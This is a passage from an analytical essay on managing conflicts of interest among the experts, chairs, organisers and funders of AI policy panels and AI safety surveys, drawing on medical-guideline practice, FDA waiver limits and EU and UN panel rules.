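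The EU AI Act's *Article 68* requires members of the scientific panel to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025) is more detailed. It says an expert can't, at any time during her term, be an employee of a provider or have a contract with one that could affect her independence. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) applied the ban from the day of application and left out the qualification about affecting independence. Taken literally, the call would have excluded anyone with a paid chatbot subscription, so the qualification is worth keeping.

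Other ties don't lead to automatic exclusion. The declaration form covers the following:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts in the past five years
- research support in the past five years, including non-monetary support, for the expert or her research organisation
- current investments of more than €10,000 in one company, or with at least 5 percent of its votes
- patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect
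- expert testimony, and posts in which she defended an opinion or represented an interest, in the past five years
- relevant interests of her spouse, children and parents.

A "yes" answer only starts an assessment. If the European Commission finds a conflict, it can reject the candidate, keep her out of certain meetings or drafting work, or require her to abstain from particular discussions and votes. The rule on shares is therefore much less strict than WHO's, under which $6,000 of shares in a relevant company should exclude a candidate. A developer's former employee who still holds a fortune in its shares could join the EU panel if officials thought they could manage the conflict. But if she holds her shares or options under a continuing agreement with the developer, that agreement might count as a prohibited contract.

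Having worked at an AI company clearly doesn't bar someone from the European Commission's panel. The members listed on its *AI Scientific Panel* page include Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, who both used to work at OpenAI, though most of the 60 are academics. The page links to every member's declaration of interests, which is more than WHO does, and this lets outsiders check what officials decided.

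The panel has to set its own procedures for applying these principles. The European Commission's *Article 8 Rules of procedure* (2025) allows it to take decisions by silence, which normally means that a text passes unless someone objects. The procedures will need to make clear who is recused, because recused members and members who agree will both be silent.

Companies can still give their views through a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission set up at the same time with members from industry, academia and civil society. This resembles the Institute of Medicine's suggestion that experts with conflicts should advise a panel without belonging to it.

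### The United Nations' panel

The UN relies on disclosure instead. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write an annual summary of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and to keep doing so if appointed. An earlier draft by the United Nations (2025) would only have encouraged disclosure.

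The resolution bars employees of the UN system but not employees of AI companies. *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*, a report by CTV News, names a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal research scientist at Microsoft among the experts chosen. More than 2,600 people applied for the 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, so the UN had enough applicants to fill the panel without these two.

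There is a case for the UN's approach. Its panel summarises research, can't prescribe policy and has no power over any company, so an employee has less opportunity to help her employer than she would on the EU panel. Company researchers also know things about current models that outsiders don't. But the resolution has no rule on recusal and doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* contrasts the UN panel with several other bodies, including the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. A member who serves "in a personal capacity" doesn't speak for her employer, but it still pays her salary.

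The UN's rule that no more than two panel members may have the same affiliation would be useful in a survey. It limits a single company to 5 percent of the seats. This is weaker than a minority limit, because ten companies could still fill half the panel. But organisers can enforce it when they send invitations, and it would prevent one developer's large safety team from dominating a speciality.

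Governments can also disagree about which ties matter. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained from the vote on the appointments and objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said there was a possible conflict of interest because the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank. The objection may have been sound, but Ukraine was at war with Russia and had other reasons to object.

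### Two exclusions in the United States

Conflict rules can also be a way to replace advisers whose advice is unwelcome. Critics say this happened twice in recent American history.

In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), barred scientists with current EPA grants from its advisory committees. He argued that people who depend on the agency's money can't advise it independently. According to the EPA, members of three committees had received about $77 million in grants over three years while serving. The concern has some basis, since a scientist who hopes to renew her grant may hesitate to tell the agency that its analysis is poor. The Institute of Medicine also counts a government grant as a financial interest.

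Pruitt's directive did not bar scientists funded by companies that the EPA regulates, and it exempted grants to state, tribal and local governments. Research grants tend to go to leading researchers, so the rule removed many well-qualified academics. The EPA had previously let grant recipients serve on its committees. In 2020 a federal court in New York struck down the ban because the agency hadn't properly explained why it had changed its policy, and the EPA did not appeal.

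In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on who should receive which vaccines. He wrote that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. He cited, among other examples, a vote in the late 1990s on a rotavirus vaccine, in which four of the eight members who voted in favour had ties to companies developing competing vaccines. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous bowel blockage.

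His defenders could add that a committee needs public confidence as well as sound judgement. The Institute of Medicine similarly says that perceived bias undermines trust in a guideline whether or not the bias is real. If many people no longer trust a committee, appointing a new one may do more good than collecting more disclosure forms.

The evidence from the committee's later years doesn't support dismissing every member. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of members declaring conflicts had fallen from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Kennedy dismissed them all, including those who had declared no conflicts. At least two of his first eight replacements had been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against a vaccine manufacturer. The Institute of Medicine lists such work as a direct financial conflict, and the Preventive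 Services Task Force's old limit could have disqualified them if they had earned enough from it.

Neither episode shows that exclusion is always a pretext. The EU's ban on employees of AI providers is narrower than Kennedy's dismissal and, unlike Pruitt's rule, concerns money from the companies under regulation. Even so, an AI company could complain that the EU automatically bars its staff but only requires people whose organisations campaign for stricter rules to declare their posts. The EU could defend this difference on the grounds that an employee's income depends directly on a company the panel may act against, while a campaigner's usually doesn't. But this defence doesn't apply to someone who would earn a good deal from stricter rules, such as the owner of a firm that sells safety tests.

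The same abuse is possible in an AI safety survey. An organiser could try to get reassuring answers by excluding everyone with a grant from a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, or alarming answers by excluding everyone who had ever taken money from an AI developer, including people who left because of what they saw there. Organisers can make this harder by publishing the exclusion rules before they draw up the list of experts, applying them to all sources of funding, and reporting how many people each rule removed.

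## Chairs, organisers and funders without conflicts

Publishing the exclusion rules in advance gives little protection if the people who wrote them have a stake in the result. Medical organisations therefore hold a panel's leaders to a stricter standard than its ordinary members and restrict what funders may do.

### Who may chair a panel

Under the Institute of Medicine's standard 2.4, neither the chair nor any co-chair should have a conflict of interest. The standard makes no exception for intellectual conflicts, so taken literally it excludes nearly everyone who has published research on the panel's main question. The committee may not have intended this, because it also suggests that a subspecialist and a generalist could lead a panel together, and nearly all subspecialists have published something relevant. NICE, whose advice the committee cites, avoids the problem by preferring a chair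 who isn't a specialist in the subject.

WHO bars anyone with a financial conflict from serving as chair, co-chair or vice-chair. Topic experts with intellectual conflicts may lead a panel, but the two leaders should then have different opinions and perspectives. WHO also suggests giving one of the posts to a methodologist, who probably has no intellectual conflict. But elsewhere in the handbook, Norris says that nobody with strong views about the treatments under consideration should chair. The two passages are compatible only if an expert can have an intellectual conflict without holding strong views, which is possible but can't be common.

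The Guidelines International Network takes a middle position. It says a panel's chair should have no direct financial conflict and no relevant indirect one, but if a conflict is unavoidable, a co-chair without conflicts should lead the panel.

The Institute's rule would stop the founder of a small AI safety field from leading a panel on that field. WHO's rule on intellectual conflicts would let her lead it alongside a co-chair who doubted the field's value, although her hope of winning grants might still count as a financial conflict and disqualify her. WHO says it based its advice on the make-up of panels largely on expert opinion and other organisations' standards, so no experiment settles which rule is better.

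### What a chair controls

A chair usually has one vote, like every other member, so the case for a stricter rule depends on her other powers. At WHO, she can help define the scope and the key questions. Before the first meeting, she and the vice-chair agree on how the panel will make decisions, including what happens if members can't reach a consensus. During meetings, she keeps the panel to its agenda, raises issues and sums up what members think. If she says that everyone seems to agree about the benefits, members with doubts may decide not to reopen the question. WHO allows her to give her own opinion in a personal capacity, but junior members may find it hard to ignore that she is the chair.

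The Institute of Medicine committee lists several ways group discussion can go wrong. A determined minority can sway everyone else, a group can reach a more extreme decision than its members would separately, and members can care more about unanimity than about the evidence. A good chair tries to prevent all of this, but a chair with a conflict has a reason to intervene only when the discussion is going against her interest.

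Choosing the members may be the greatest power, because neither recusal nor the minority limit prevents committee stacking. WHO staff choose the panel, which limits a chair's opportunity to stack it, but a chair who picks the other members herself faces no such check.

*Conflicts of Interest and Development of Clinical Practice Guidelines*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2009 report, describes a guideline on anaemia in patients with chronic kidney disease. Of the 16 members of the group that wrote it, 14 had received consulting fees, speaking fees or research money from at least one company that the guideline could affect. One of these companies was the main funder, and the chair and co-chair both had financial ties to it. The group recommended a higher dose of a drug that this company made, although the lead investigator of a study of this approach had reportedly told the group that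 the study had ended early and advised waiting for the results. The results came out at the same time as the guideline and showed harm to patients.

Nobody can tell from this account whether the leaders' ties affected the decision not to wait. The group may have had a deadline. But a chair has a lot of influence over timing, and a rule that only bars conflicted members from voting on recommendations doesn't limit that influence.

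### Methodologists in charge

The American College of Chest Physicians went further than changing its chairs. Thrombosis specialists led the work on earlier editions of its guidelines on antithrombotic treatment, which prevents and treats blood clots. The guidelines date from 1986. For the ninth edition, published in 2012, the college put a methodologist largely free of conflicts in charge of each section, according to its *Introduction to the Ninth Edition*.

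Guyatt and colleagues had proposed the model in 2010. Specialists with conflicts could still sit on the panel, unless the conflicts were too serious, and work with the methodologists on the recommendations. But a methodologist had final responsibility for presenting the evidence and rating its quality. The college also barred panellists from discussing any recommendation on which they had declared a primary conflict, as Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues report in *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*.

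The model is meant to keep the specialists' knowledge while taking away their control. A thrombosis specialist may know that a trial used an outdated dose, and the methodologist needs to hear about it. The Institute of Medicine committee criticised a different arrangement, used by the US National Institutes of Health, that completely isolates the people who review the evidence from those who write the recommendations. The committee feared that neither group would then understand the details well enough.

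*Guideline conflict of interest management and methodology heavily impacts on the strength* (Agoritsas, Neumann and colleagues, 2017) compared the eighth and ninth editions of the American College of Chest Physicians' antithrombotic guidelines. In the ninth edition, weak recommendations had replaced many of the strong ones. The comparison can't separate the effect of conflict management from that of methodology. According to *Antithrombotic Therapy and Prevention of Thrombosis, 9th ed*, the college had changed who had editorial responsibility, how it managed conflicts and how it applied GRADE, all at the same time.

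Any of these changes could have weakened the recommendations. A specialist who consults for a drug company might insist on a strong recommendation that a methodologist would reject. A methodologist who applied GRADE more strictly would also downgrade weak evidence, even if no specialist had taken company money. New trials had also appeared between the editions. To isolate the effect of conflicts, researchers would have to give the same evidence and GRADE instructions to several panels that differed only in their leaders' conflicts.

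A weaker recommendation is not necessarily a better one. If a treatment helps nearly everyone, a cautious panel will leave some patients without it. Guyatt also co-wrote the evaluation of the model he had proposed, which could be an intellectual conflict under his own definition.

An AI safety survey could use the same division of labour. A specialist in survey design or forecasting with no stake in AI would run it, and safety researchers would advise on which items make sense. She would have less evidence to appeal to than a guideline methodologist, who can send a panel back to the systematic review when it starts to rely on opinion. But she could still control the wording, sampling and analysis, where an organiser's conflict of interest can most distort the results.

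### The sepsis guideline and its funder

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign produced treatment guidelines for severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The drug company Eli Lilly provided most of the money, and many members of the panel had ties to it. Lilly sold the sepsis drug rhAPC, which the guidelines recommended for some patients.

In 2006 Peter Eichacker and colleagues alleged in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the guidelines belonged to a three-part marketing strategy. According to the National Academies committee's summary, the company would market the drug directly to doctors, pay for a task force on rationing intensive care, and raise awareness of severe sepsis through a campaign that would lead to treatment guidelines. The Infectious Diseases Society of America declined to endorse the guidelines because of how the group had developed them, the system it used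 to rate evidence, and the sponsorship.

Lilly and the guideline group replied that they had relied on high-quality randomised trials. Their critics thought the group had neglected the drug's side effects, and said that relying on such trials was part of the problem. Nobody was likely to run a randomised trial that withheld antibiotics from some patients with severe sepsis, so a rating system that gave little weight to other kinds of study could make a new drug look better supported than standard care. A funder can therefore benefit from a method that looks neutral, even if nobody chose it for that reason.

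In 2011 Lilly withdrew the drug after a new trial found that it didn't improve survival. This doesn't prove that the funding had distorted the earlier advice. The first large trial had found a benefit, so an independent panel might have recommended the drug too, but its advice would have been easier to believe. A later revision of the guidelines reported no industry funding for its meetings, although only seven of its 24 authors reported no potential conflicts.

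### Rules for funders

Under the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standard, funders should have no role in developing a guideline, but the standard doesn't limit who may fund one. The 2009 committee had gone further, recommending that guideline groups take no direct funding from medical product companies or their foundations and that they publish the source and amount of all funding for each guideline.

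WHO's staff manual bars commercial entities from funding WHO guidelines, directly or indirectly. Norris's handbook extends the ban to organisations that aren't at "arm's length" from a business, such as associations that represent companies. Private foundations may fund guidelines, and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded work on the handbook. Private funders may watch a panel's meetings, but they can't contribute to the evidence review or the recommendations.

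WHO also restricts non-financial contributions from companies. A company with an interest in a guideline may contribute information or opinions only where they are essential, and WHO must give all interested companies the same opportunity and report their participation. Company representatives can't attend the meetings where the final recommendations are decided.

The 2009 committee heard that a systematic review of a complex topic could cost $300,000 to $350,000 or more, and that some smaller medical societies struggled to pay for guidelines without industry support. An AI survey doesn't need such a review, so its organisers have a weaker excuse for accepting a developer's money.

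The College of Chest Physicians still accepted outside sponsors at the time of the 2009 report, but it hid the sponsors' and the guideline authors' identities from each other. Its executive office raised the money, ideally from at least three to five sources for each guideline unless the college paid for it. The authors didn't learn the sponsors' names until publication. The sponsors couldn't suggest topics or review drafts, and the college didn't tell them who was on the panel or what questions it was considering. This makes it hard for an author to please a sponsor deliberately, but it doesn't stop an organisation from choosing topics that will attract sponsors, such as how to use a product rather than whether to use it.

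### Four powers of a survey's organisers

A survey has no chair, but its organisers have most of a chair's powers and some that a chair lacks. They write the items, invite the respondents, combine the scores and interpret the results. A conflict of interest could influence each of these tasks even if every respondent answered honestly.

**Writing the items.** WHO tells its staff that a guideline's questions strongly influence its final recommendations. A survey organiser with ties to a developer could ask which research would make powerful models safer and never ask whether companies should delay building them. She could also split a research area she likes into several items. Suppose three areas all deserve a score of 15, but with so few raters, chance typically moves each score up or down by about 2 points. If she lists one of these areas as three items, the highest of the three will score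 about 16.7 on average and will often outrank areas that are just as good. Organisers can reduce these risks by having people with different interests draft the list and by publishing it for comment before sending invitations.

The choice of whom to invite can skew a survey's results, much as stacking a committee can skew its decisions. Suppose one school of thought rates a risk at 4 on a five-point scale and another rates it at 2. With 30 respondents from the first and ten from the second, the average is 3.5. With the numbers reversed, it is 2.5. An organiser who invites the people she knows could produce either result without intending to. A written selection rule, such as inviting everyone who has published at certain conferences, gives her less discretion, although she can still choose the conferences.

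**Combining the scores.** The organisers of the 2025 priorities survey multiplied average importance by average tractability. There is nothing wrong with that, but adding the two numbers would be just as reasonable and can produce a different ranking:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very important but difficult | 5.0 | 3.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Fairly important and fairly easy | 3.9 | 3.9 | 15.2 | 7.8 |

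The second area ranks higher if the organisers multiply, and the first if they add. Organisers also decide how many ratings an area needs before they rank it and whether to give some experts more weight. If they make these choices after seeing the data, a preference for one area can decide the result without anyone noticing. Publishing the formula before the survey opens prevents this and takes almost no effort.

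Most readers will see only the summary, and organisers decide which findings go into it. If 55 percent of respondents agree with a statement, one organiser can report that most experts support it and another that experts are divided. An organiser may also draw conclusions about questions she didn't ask, for example by treating a high rating for a research area as support for a new law. It would help to have someone who disagrees with her check the summary against the data. The 2009 committee warned that a company can affect which parts of a guideline people hear about even if it pays only to distribute the finished version.

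These powers are a reason to be stricter with organisers than with respondents, because an organiser with a conflict can distort the whole survey's result rather than one person's ratings. Three or four people without financial ties to a developer are also much easier to find than hundreds.

### The chairs of the European code

The European Union gave a small group similar powers when it commissioned a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's contents therefore affect the costs of every frontier developer that operates in Europe.

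The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited companies, civil society groups and academics to take part, and asked independent experts to volunteer as chairs. Chairs would set agendas, moderate discussions and turn other people's comments into a draft. Applicants had to declare any direct or indirect interests, and could have "no financial interest or other interest" that might affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity.

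As written, this rule is closer to the Institute of Medicine's than to WHO's, because it covers more than money. In practice, its effect depends heavily on which non-financial interests officials think could affect someone's independence. The AI Office said only that it "might" publish the chairs' declarations, so outsiders had no guarantee that they could check its decisions.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 13 chairs and vice-chairs and states that they were selected partly because they had no financial interests. They had to work through 427 submissions to the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. No participant could easily check how the chairs and vice-chairs had treated each comment, so the process depended heavily on trust in them.

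AI companies took part in the general meetings and also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The AI Office justified these workshops by saying that the code was mainly addressed to the companies, and it promised to share the minutes with the other participants. A commentary in Euronews (2024) argued that the companies would still dominate the drafting, which made the chairs' independence crucial. By March 2025 the chairs were planning extra workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

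The commentary is right that independent chairs matter more when companies have extra access, but independence solves only part of the problem. A chair with no shares and no consulting work can still get a one-sided picture if she hears more from companies than from anyone else. WHO's rule on equal opportunity wouldn't have helped, because it applies only between companies. The best remedy is to give the other side comparable time with the chairs, as the later workshops were meant to do.

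The call for chairs had two other weaknesses. The work was unpaid, although it required time every week and some intensive periods between September 2024 and April 2025. Chairs therefore needed other income, and their employers may have had interests of their own. The call also applied its independence test only to the chairs, although the AI Office expected to hire a contractor to help with logistics and with consolidating comments. Consolidation is one of an organiser's four powers.

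### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed. About 30 governments and several international organisations nominated an advisory panel, and the UK government provides the secretariat. Frontier developers and other organisations commented on drafts, but the independent writers decided what to include. WHO treats outside reviewers similarly.

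Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs the report. He doesn't work for a frontier developer, so he avoids the most obvious financial conflict. But he has often warned publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI with philanthropic money. His publications alone would count as an intellectual conflict under the Institute of Medicine's rule, while WHO's rule would allow him to lead the work alongside someone who thought the risks were smaller.

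The case for choosing him anyway is that few scientists have his standing, and governments might have paid less attention to a report led by an unknown methodologist. The advisory panel and the large group of writers also limit one person's influence. Still, a reader who suspects the report exaggerates the danger has more reason to trust it if a known sceptic helped lead it.

Several of the same people also lead other exercises. Bengio and Daniel Privitera, a lead writer of the 2025 report, were both among the chairs and vice-chairs of the European code. Sören Mindermann, who led the scientific work on the 2025 report, was a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus. This overlap is natural in a small field and isn't a conflict of interest in itself, but if the three documents agree on a priority, they shouldn't count as three independent opinions.

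### Who pays for AI safety surveys

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, has funded much of the work on surveying AI experts. Besides IAPS, it has supported two other non-profits, the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts, whose 2023 survey collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers.

The foundation would probably satisfy WHO's rule on funders. Its donors' stake in Anthropic doesn't make it a business or put it under Anthropic's control, and WHO accepts money from foundations whose donors became rich in industry. Its funding of AI safety research is a more serious concern. High survey rankings for the research areas the foundation favours would make its past grants look wise, and an organiser who needs another grant next year will know this even if nobody at the foundation mentions it.

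Organisers could copy most of the Chest Physicians' precautions. They could raise money from several funders with different views on AI, and sign an agreement that no funder will suggest items, nominate respondents or see the results before publication. They could also publish how much each funder gave. Keeping organisers from knowing who their funders are would be harder, because so few foundations pay for this kind of work that most organisers could guess.

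## When too few experts are free of conflicts

Independent funders are scarce in AI safety, and independent experts may be too. A minority limit or a ban on developers' employees works only if organisers can find enough other people who know the subject. Medical organisations have the same difficulty. "The people who know the most about it have the most conflicts," one senior guideline developer told interviewers for *Managing Conflicts of Interest*.

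Some people conclude from this that organisers should let experts with conflicts take part fully and simply disclose their ties. The strongest version of the argument has three premises:

1. Frontier developers' employees and grant recipients know things about AI safety that other experts don't.
2. Nobody else can supply this knowledge.
3. Leaving these people out costs more accuracy than it gains by reducing bias.

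The Institute of Medicine accepted much of the first two premises. Its 2011 committee wrote that experts with valuable insight "may simply be without substitutes", but it wanted those with conflicts to serve as consultants and reviewers. So the argument works only if conflicted experts are needed to vote or rate, and not just to inform the people who do. On the third premise, the Searle Civil Justice Institute noted in a 2013 report that commentators inside and outside the FDA had warned that strict limits on conflicted committee members could weaken the agency's decisions.

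### Where AI safety researchers work

Developers' employees know some things that outsiders don't. They can test models before release, see how often safeguards fail in use, and learn which safety methods their colleagues tried and abandoned. This knowledge matters for a survey item on what the newest models can do, but much less for an item on whether changes to liability law would make developers more careful, a question that a lawyer may understand better.

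Some of this knowledge is also confidential. If an employee knows about a failed test but her contract forbids her to tell a panel about it, the panel gains little from her knowledge. In a survey, she can let the test influence her rating without describing it, which is a good reason to include her as a respondent.

Most AI safety researchers probably don't work for a frontier developer. The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, lists the equivalent of about 620 full-time workers on technical AI safety at 68 organisations. Anthropic had 40 of them, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, a total of 90, or about 15 percent. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests developers' models, had the most, with 50. A separate list of 489 people in policy, governance and advocacy includes 20 at developers, though it omits Anthropic's policy staff.

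These numbers are rough. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The technical list includes one organisation twice and leaves out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without calling it that. A member of a Berkeley research centre listed with 10 people estimated that it had 18. The company figures could be just as far off. Developers' share of safety researchers would be about a third if they employed three times as many as listed, or about 8 percent if there were instead twice as many everywhere else.

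Industry's share is somewhat higher in the 2025 survey and in published language research, at more than a quarter, but both figures include companies that aren't frontier developers.

Nobody seems to have counted the researchers who take developers' money without working for them. The staff lists don't record funding, and researchers sometimes leave company grants out of their published declarations. The size of the shortage depends heavily on how organisers define a conflict. Organisers who count only salaries and shares should find hundreds of eligible experts. Those who also count grants from foundations whose donors own part of a developer would rule out a large part of the non-profit sector.

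### The American limits on waivers

The FDA's advisory committees provide the closest test of whether other people can replace conflicted experts. A 2007 law barred members from a committee meeting if its outcome could affect their own or their immediate family's financial interests. Under *21 USC 379d1*, the health secretary could waive the ban if a committee needed someone's "essential expertise", and could let that person take part with or without a vote. Congress also capped the rate of these exceptions and lowered the cap each year until 2012, when it was a quarter below the 2007 level. To offset the expected loss of members, the U.S. Code required the FDA to recruit more widely, for example at universities and through medical societies and patient groups.

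The limits took effect on 1 October 2007. Over the next 12 months, the number of empty seats rose from 168 to 210, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009). On the human drug committees, it rose from 57 to 91. These committees received 240 nominations, but only 51 nominees were qualified and still willing to serve after the FDA explained the requirements, including the conflict rules. The cancer drug committee received 108 nominations, and only four nominees met both conditions.

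Vacancies can come from slow appointments or a lack of interest as well as from conflict rules, so this may not be strong evidence that independent experts are scarce. In the same year, the FDA filled none of the 11 open seats on its veterinary committee, although it had 105 qualified, willing nominees. A radiation safety committee that held no meetings had no nominees, and all 15 of its seats stayed empty.

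In 2012 Congress repealed the 2007 restrictions. Members with a disqualifying interest still needed a waiver under general federal ethics law, but the FDA could grant any number of waivers. *Conflict of Interest Reform*, an article in the drug-regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, suggested that the change could make seats easier to fill but might not alter the agency's practice much.

| Date | Cap on waivers | Vacant seats |
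|---|---|---|
| End of September 2007 | No | 168 |
| End of September 2008 | Yes | 210 |
| Fiscal year 2012 | Yes | As many as 24 percent |
| End of fiscal year 2013 | No | 14 percent |
| End of fiscal year 2020 | No | 14 percent |
| End of fiscal year 2021 | No | 21 percent |
| End of fiscal year 2024 | No | 28 percent |

The FDA's advisory committee vacancy rate fell to 14 percent a year after Congress removed the cap. Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* called this an all-time low, though vacancies remained higher on the drug committees. The drop fits the argument that experts without conflicts are scarce, but Pink Sheet's *Conflict Over Conflicts* reports that the FDA had already been reducing vacancies before the law changed. By 2024 the rate had doubled again with no cap in place.

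The FDA also made little use of its new freedom. It granted 47 waivers in fiscal 2008, under the cap, and only 12 in fiscal 2024. The FDA's *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures* counts 762 people whom the agency contacted about serving at a meeting. Of these, 49 didn't serve because of potential conflicts, and 264 didn't serve for other reasons. Conflicts were therefore probably not the main obstacle, although the figure of 49 may understate the effect of the rules, because staff have little reason to contact someone whose conflict they already know about.

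Conflicts of interest were a serious obstacle for some topics. According to the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2021’s Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*, 14 of that year's 26 waivers were for three meetings on subjects with few available experts. For a cancer drug meeting in February 2021, the agency contacted 22 people. Nine couldn't serve because of potential conflicts, and four of the ten who attended needed waivers, so at least 13 of the 22 had a financial interest serious enough to keep them from serving or require a waiver. The FDA had a much easier time filling a new digital health committee in fiscal 2024. It received 300 nominations, found 47 people who were qualified and willing, and filled all nine seats.

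Organisers of an AI safety survey should therefore check, for each question, whether enough experts are free of conflicts. They may find many independent experts on how to report AI accidents, but almost none on how to supervise the AI agents that a developer uses in its own research.

### A pool of 200 experts

A shortage of experts without conflicts affects a panel and a survey very differently. Suppose 120 of a field's 200 experts have conflicts. This share is much higher than the staff counts suggest, but it could be realistic if organisers also count grants and free access to models as conflicts.

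For a panel of 15 with a majority free of conflicts, the organisers need eight of the other 80 experts, or one in ten. Even if only about a fifth of them were suitable and willing, as with nominees to the FDA's drug committees in 2008, the organisers would have 17 candidates. They would have too few only if the rate were about as low as the cancer drug committee's, which would leave them with three.

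A survey needs many more people than a guideline panel. If 40 percent of each group answer, the organisers receive 32 replies from experts without conflicts and 48 from experts with them. To keep experts with conflicts in the minority, the organisers can use at most 31 of those 48 replies and must discard 17. They would have to discard them at random, since anyone who chose after reading the answers could skew the result.

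The organisers could instead invite only 77 of the conflicted experts and expect about 31 replies. But the number of replies varies by chance, and nearly half the time the conflicted respondents would still equal or outnumber the others. Weighting the replies is better. If each conflicted respondent counts as 0.65 of a person, all 48 together have about as much influence as 31 people. The average is then about as precise as one from 76 equally weighted respondents, compared with 63 if the organisers discard replies.

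The survey organizers could also try harder to reach the 80 experts without conflicts. If 49 of them (61 percent) replied, the organizers could keep all 48 conflicted respondents at full weight. But only about 10 percent of the people invited to the 2025 survey responded.

### When exclusion makes a survey less accurate

A survey average can be wrong because conflicts push it in one direction, or because it comes from so few people that it varies a lot by chance. Leaving out conflicted experts reduces the first problem and worsens the second. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error:

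mean squared error = (share with conflicts × bias)² + spread² ÷ number of respondents

Here, bias is how far conflicts shift the average rating of the people who have them. Spread is the standard deviation of individual ratings, a measure of how much experts differ from one another. Suppose the spread is one point on a five-point scale. For the 80 replies in the example, the best choice depends on the bias as follows:

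| Replies the organisers use | Number | Share with conflicts | Most accurate if the bias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | 60 percent | Below 0.17 points |
| Enough to meet the minority limit | 63 | 49 percent | 0.17 to 0.25 points |
| Only those without conflicts | 32 | None | Above 0.25 points |

Discarding replies to meet the minority limit is best only within a narrow range. If the organisers weight the replies instead, the range widens to between 0.07 and 0.27 points.

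The calculation changes when few people rate each item. Each respondent to the 2025 survey rated about ten of its 105 areas. If these 80 experts did the same, each area would get seven or eight ratings, about three of them from experts without conflicts. Excluding the conflicted experts would then improve accuracy only if the bias were more than about three quarters of a point. So the third premise is plausible for items with few raters, but much less so for a question that every respondent answers.

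The formula assumes that both groups are equally well informed. If developers' employees know more, excluding them does more harm than the table suggests. Outsiders who haven't seen an important test result may all make the same mistake, and inviting more outsiders won't correct it. Nobody has measured the bias among AI experts, so organisers can't yet tell which row applies to them. Cooper and Golec's early paper found that expertise on the FDA's committees fell sharply after conflicted members left, but this doesn't show how many more decisions were wrong.

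Accuracy isn't the only consideration. Organisers might accept a slightly less precise average if legislators are more likely to believe it.

### Advice without a vote

Organisers can also use what conflicted experts know without giving them a vote. The first edition of WHO's handbook describes a procedure called an evidence jury for groups with too many conflicts. The jury is made up of the members without conflicts, who must be at least two thirds of the group. The other experts present their evidence and opinions, then leave, and the jury develops the recommendations in a closed session.

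The procedure needs more independent people than a simple minority limit does. Eight jurors can hear from at most four conflicted experts, whereas an ordinary panel with eight independent members can include seven conflicted ones. The procedure therefore helps a group that lacks specialist knowledge only if the group has enough independent voters.

*European Association of Endoscopic Surgery Clinical Practice Guideline Protocol* (Huo, Morales Conde and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar plan for a guideline on acute inflammation of the gallbladder. The voters will include four surgeons, three other specialists and two patients. Panel members with significant conflicts will become external advisers, who will join all discussions of the evidence and how to weigh it but won't vote or discuss the final recommendations. Gordon Guyatt, who helped to create GRADE, will check that the panel follows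 these rules and won't vote.

This arrangement avoids a problem that NICE's guideline developers described in the interviews. One chair would have valued comments from two experts, but both had a conflict on the same question and had to leave the room. Under the surgical protocol, they could have spoken before leaving.

Under the protocol, voters should have no significant intellectual conflicts, but the surgeons presumably still earn money from the operation that the guideline is about. A panel on gallbladder surgery could hardly do without surgeons, though, and these four would be less than half of the voters.

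The greater weakness is that voters may depend on the advisers for their facts. Suppose a developer has run ten tests on a new model and three of them found a dangerous capability. An employee who tells a panel only about four of the reassuring tests has said nothing false, but the panel may vote as she would have. AI panels often have no equivalent of the systematic review where surgical panellists can look up a trial.

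An AI panel can reduce this dependence by asking for full written evidence. It could ask the employee to list every test the company ran, including those whose results she can't reveal, so that the panel knows what is missing. It could also put the same questions to another developer and an outside testing body, and have each answer before seeing the other replies. For a survey, organisers could turn the answers into a short briefing for all respondents. Someone without conflicts would need to edit the briefing, because it could sway every rating.

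### Rivals on the same panel

If a panel has to include members with conflicts, Norris advises WHO staff to balance their perspectives. Organisers of an AI safety panel might try to do this by inviting employees of rival developers, hoping that one company's bias will cancel out another's.

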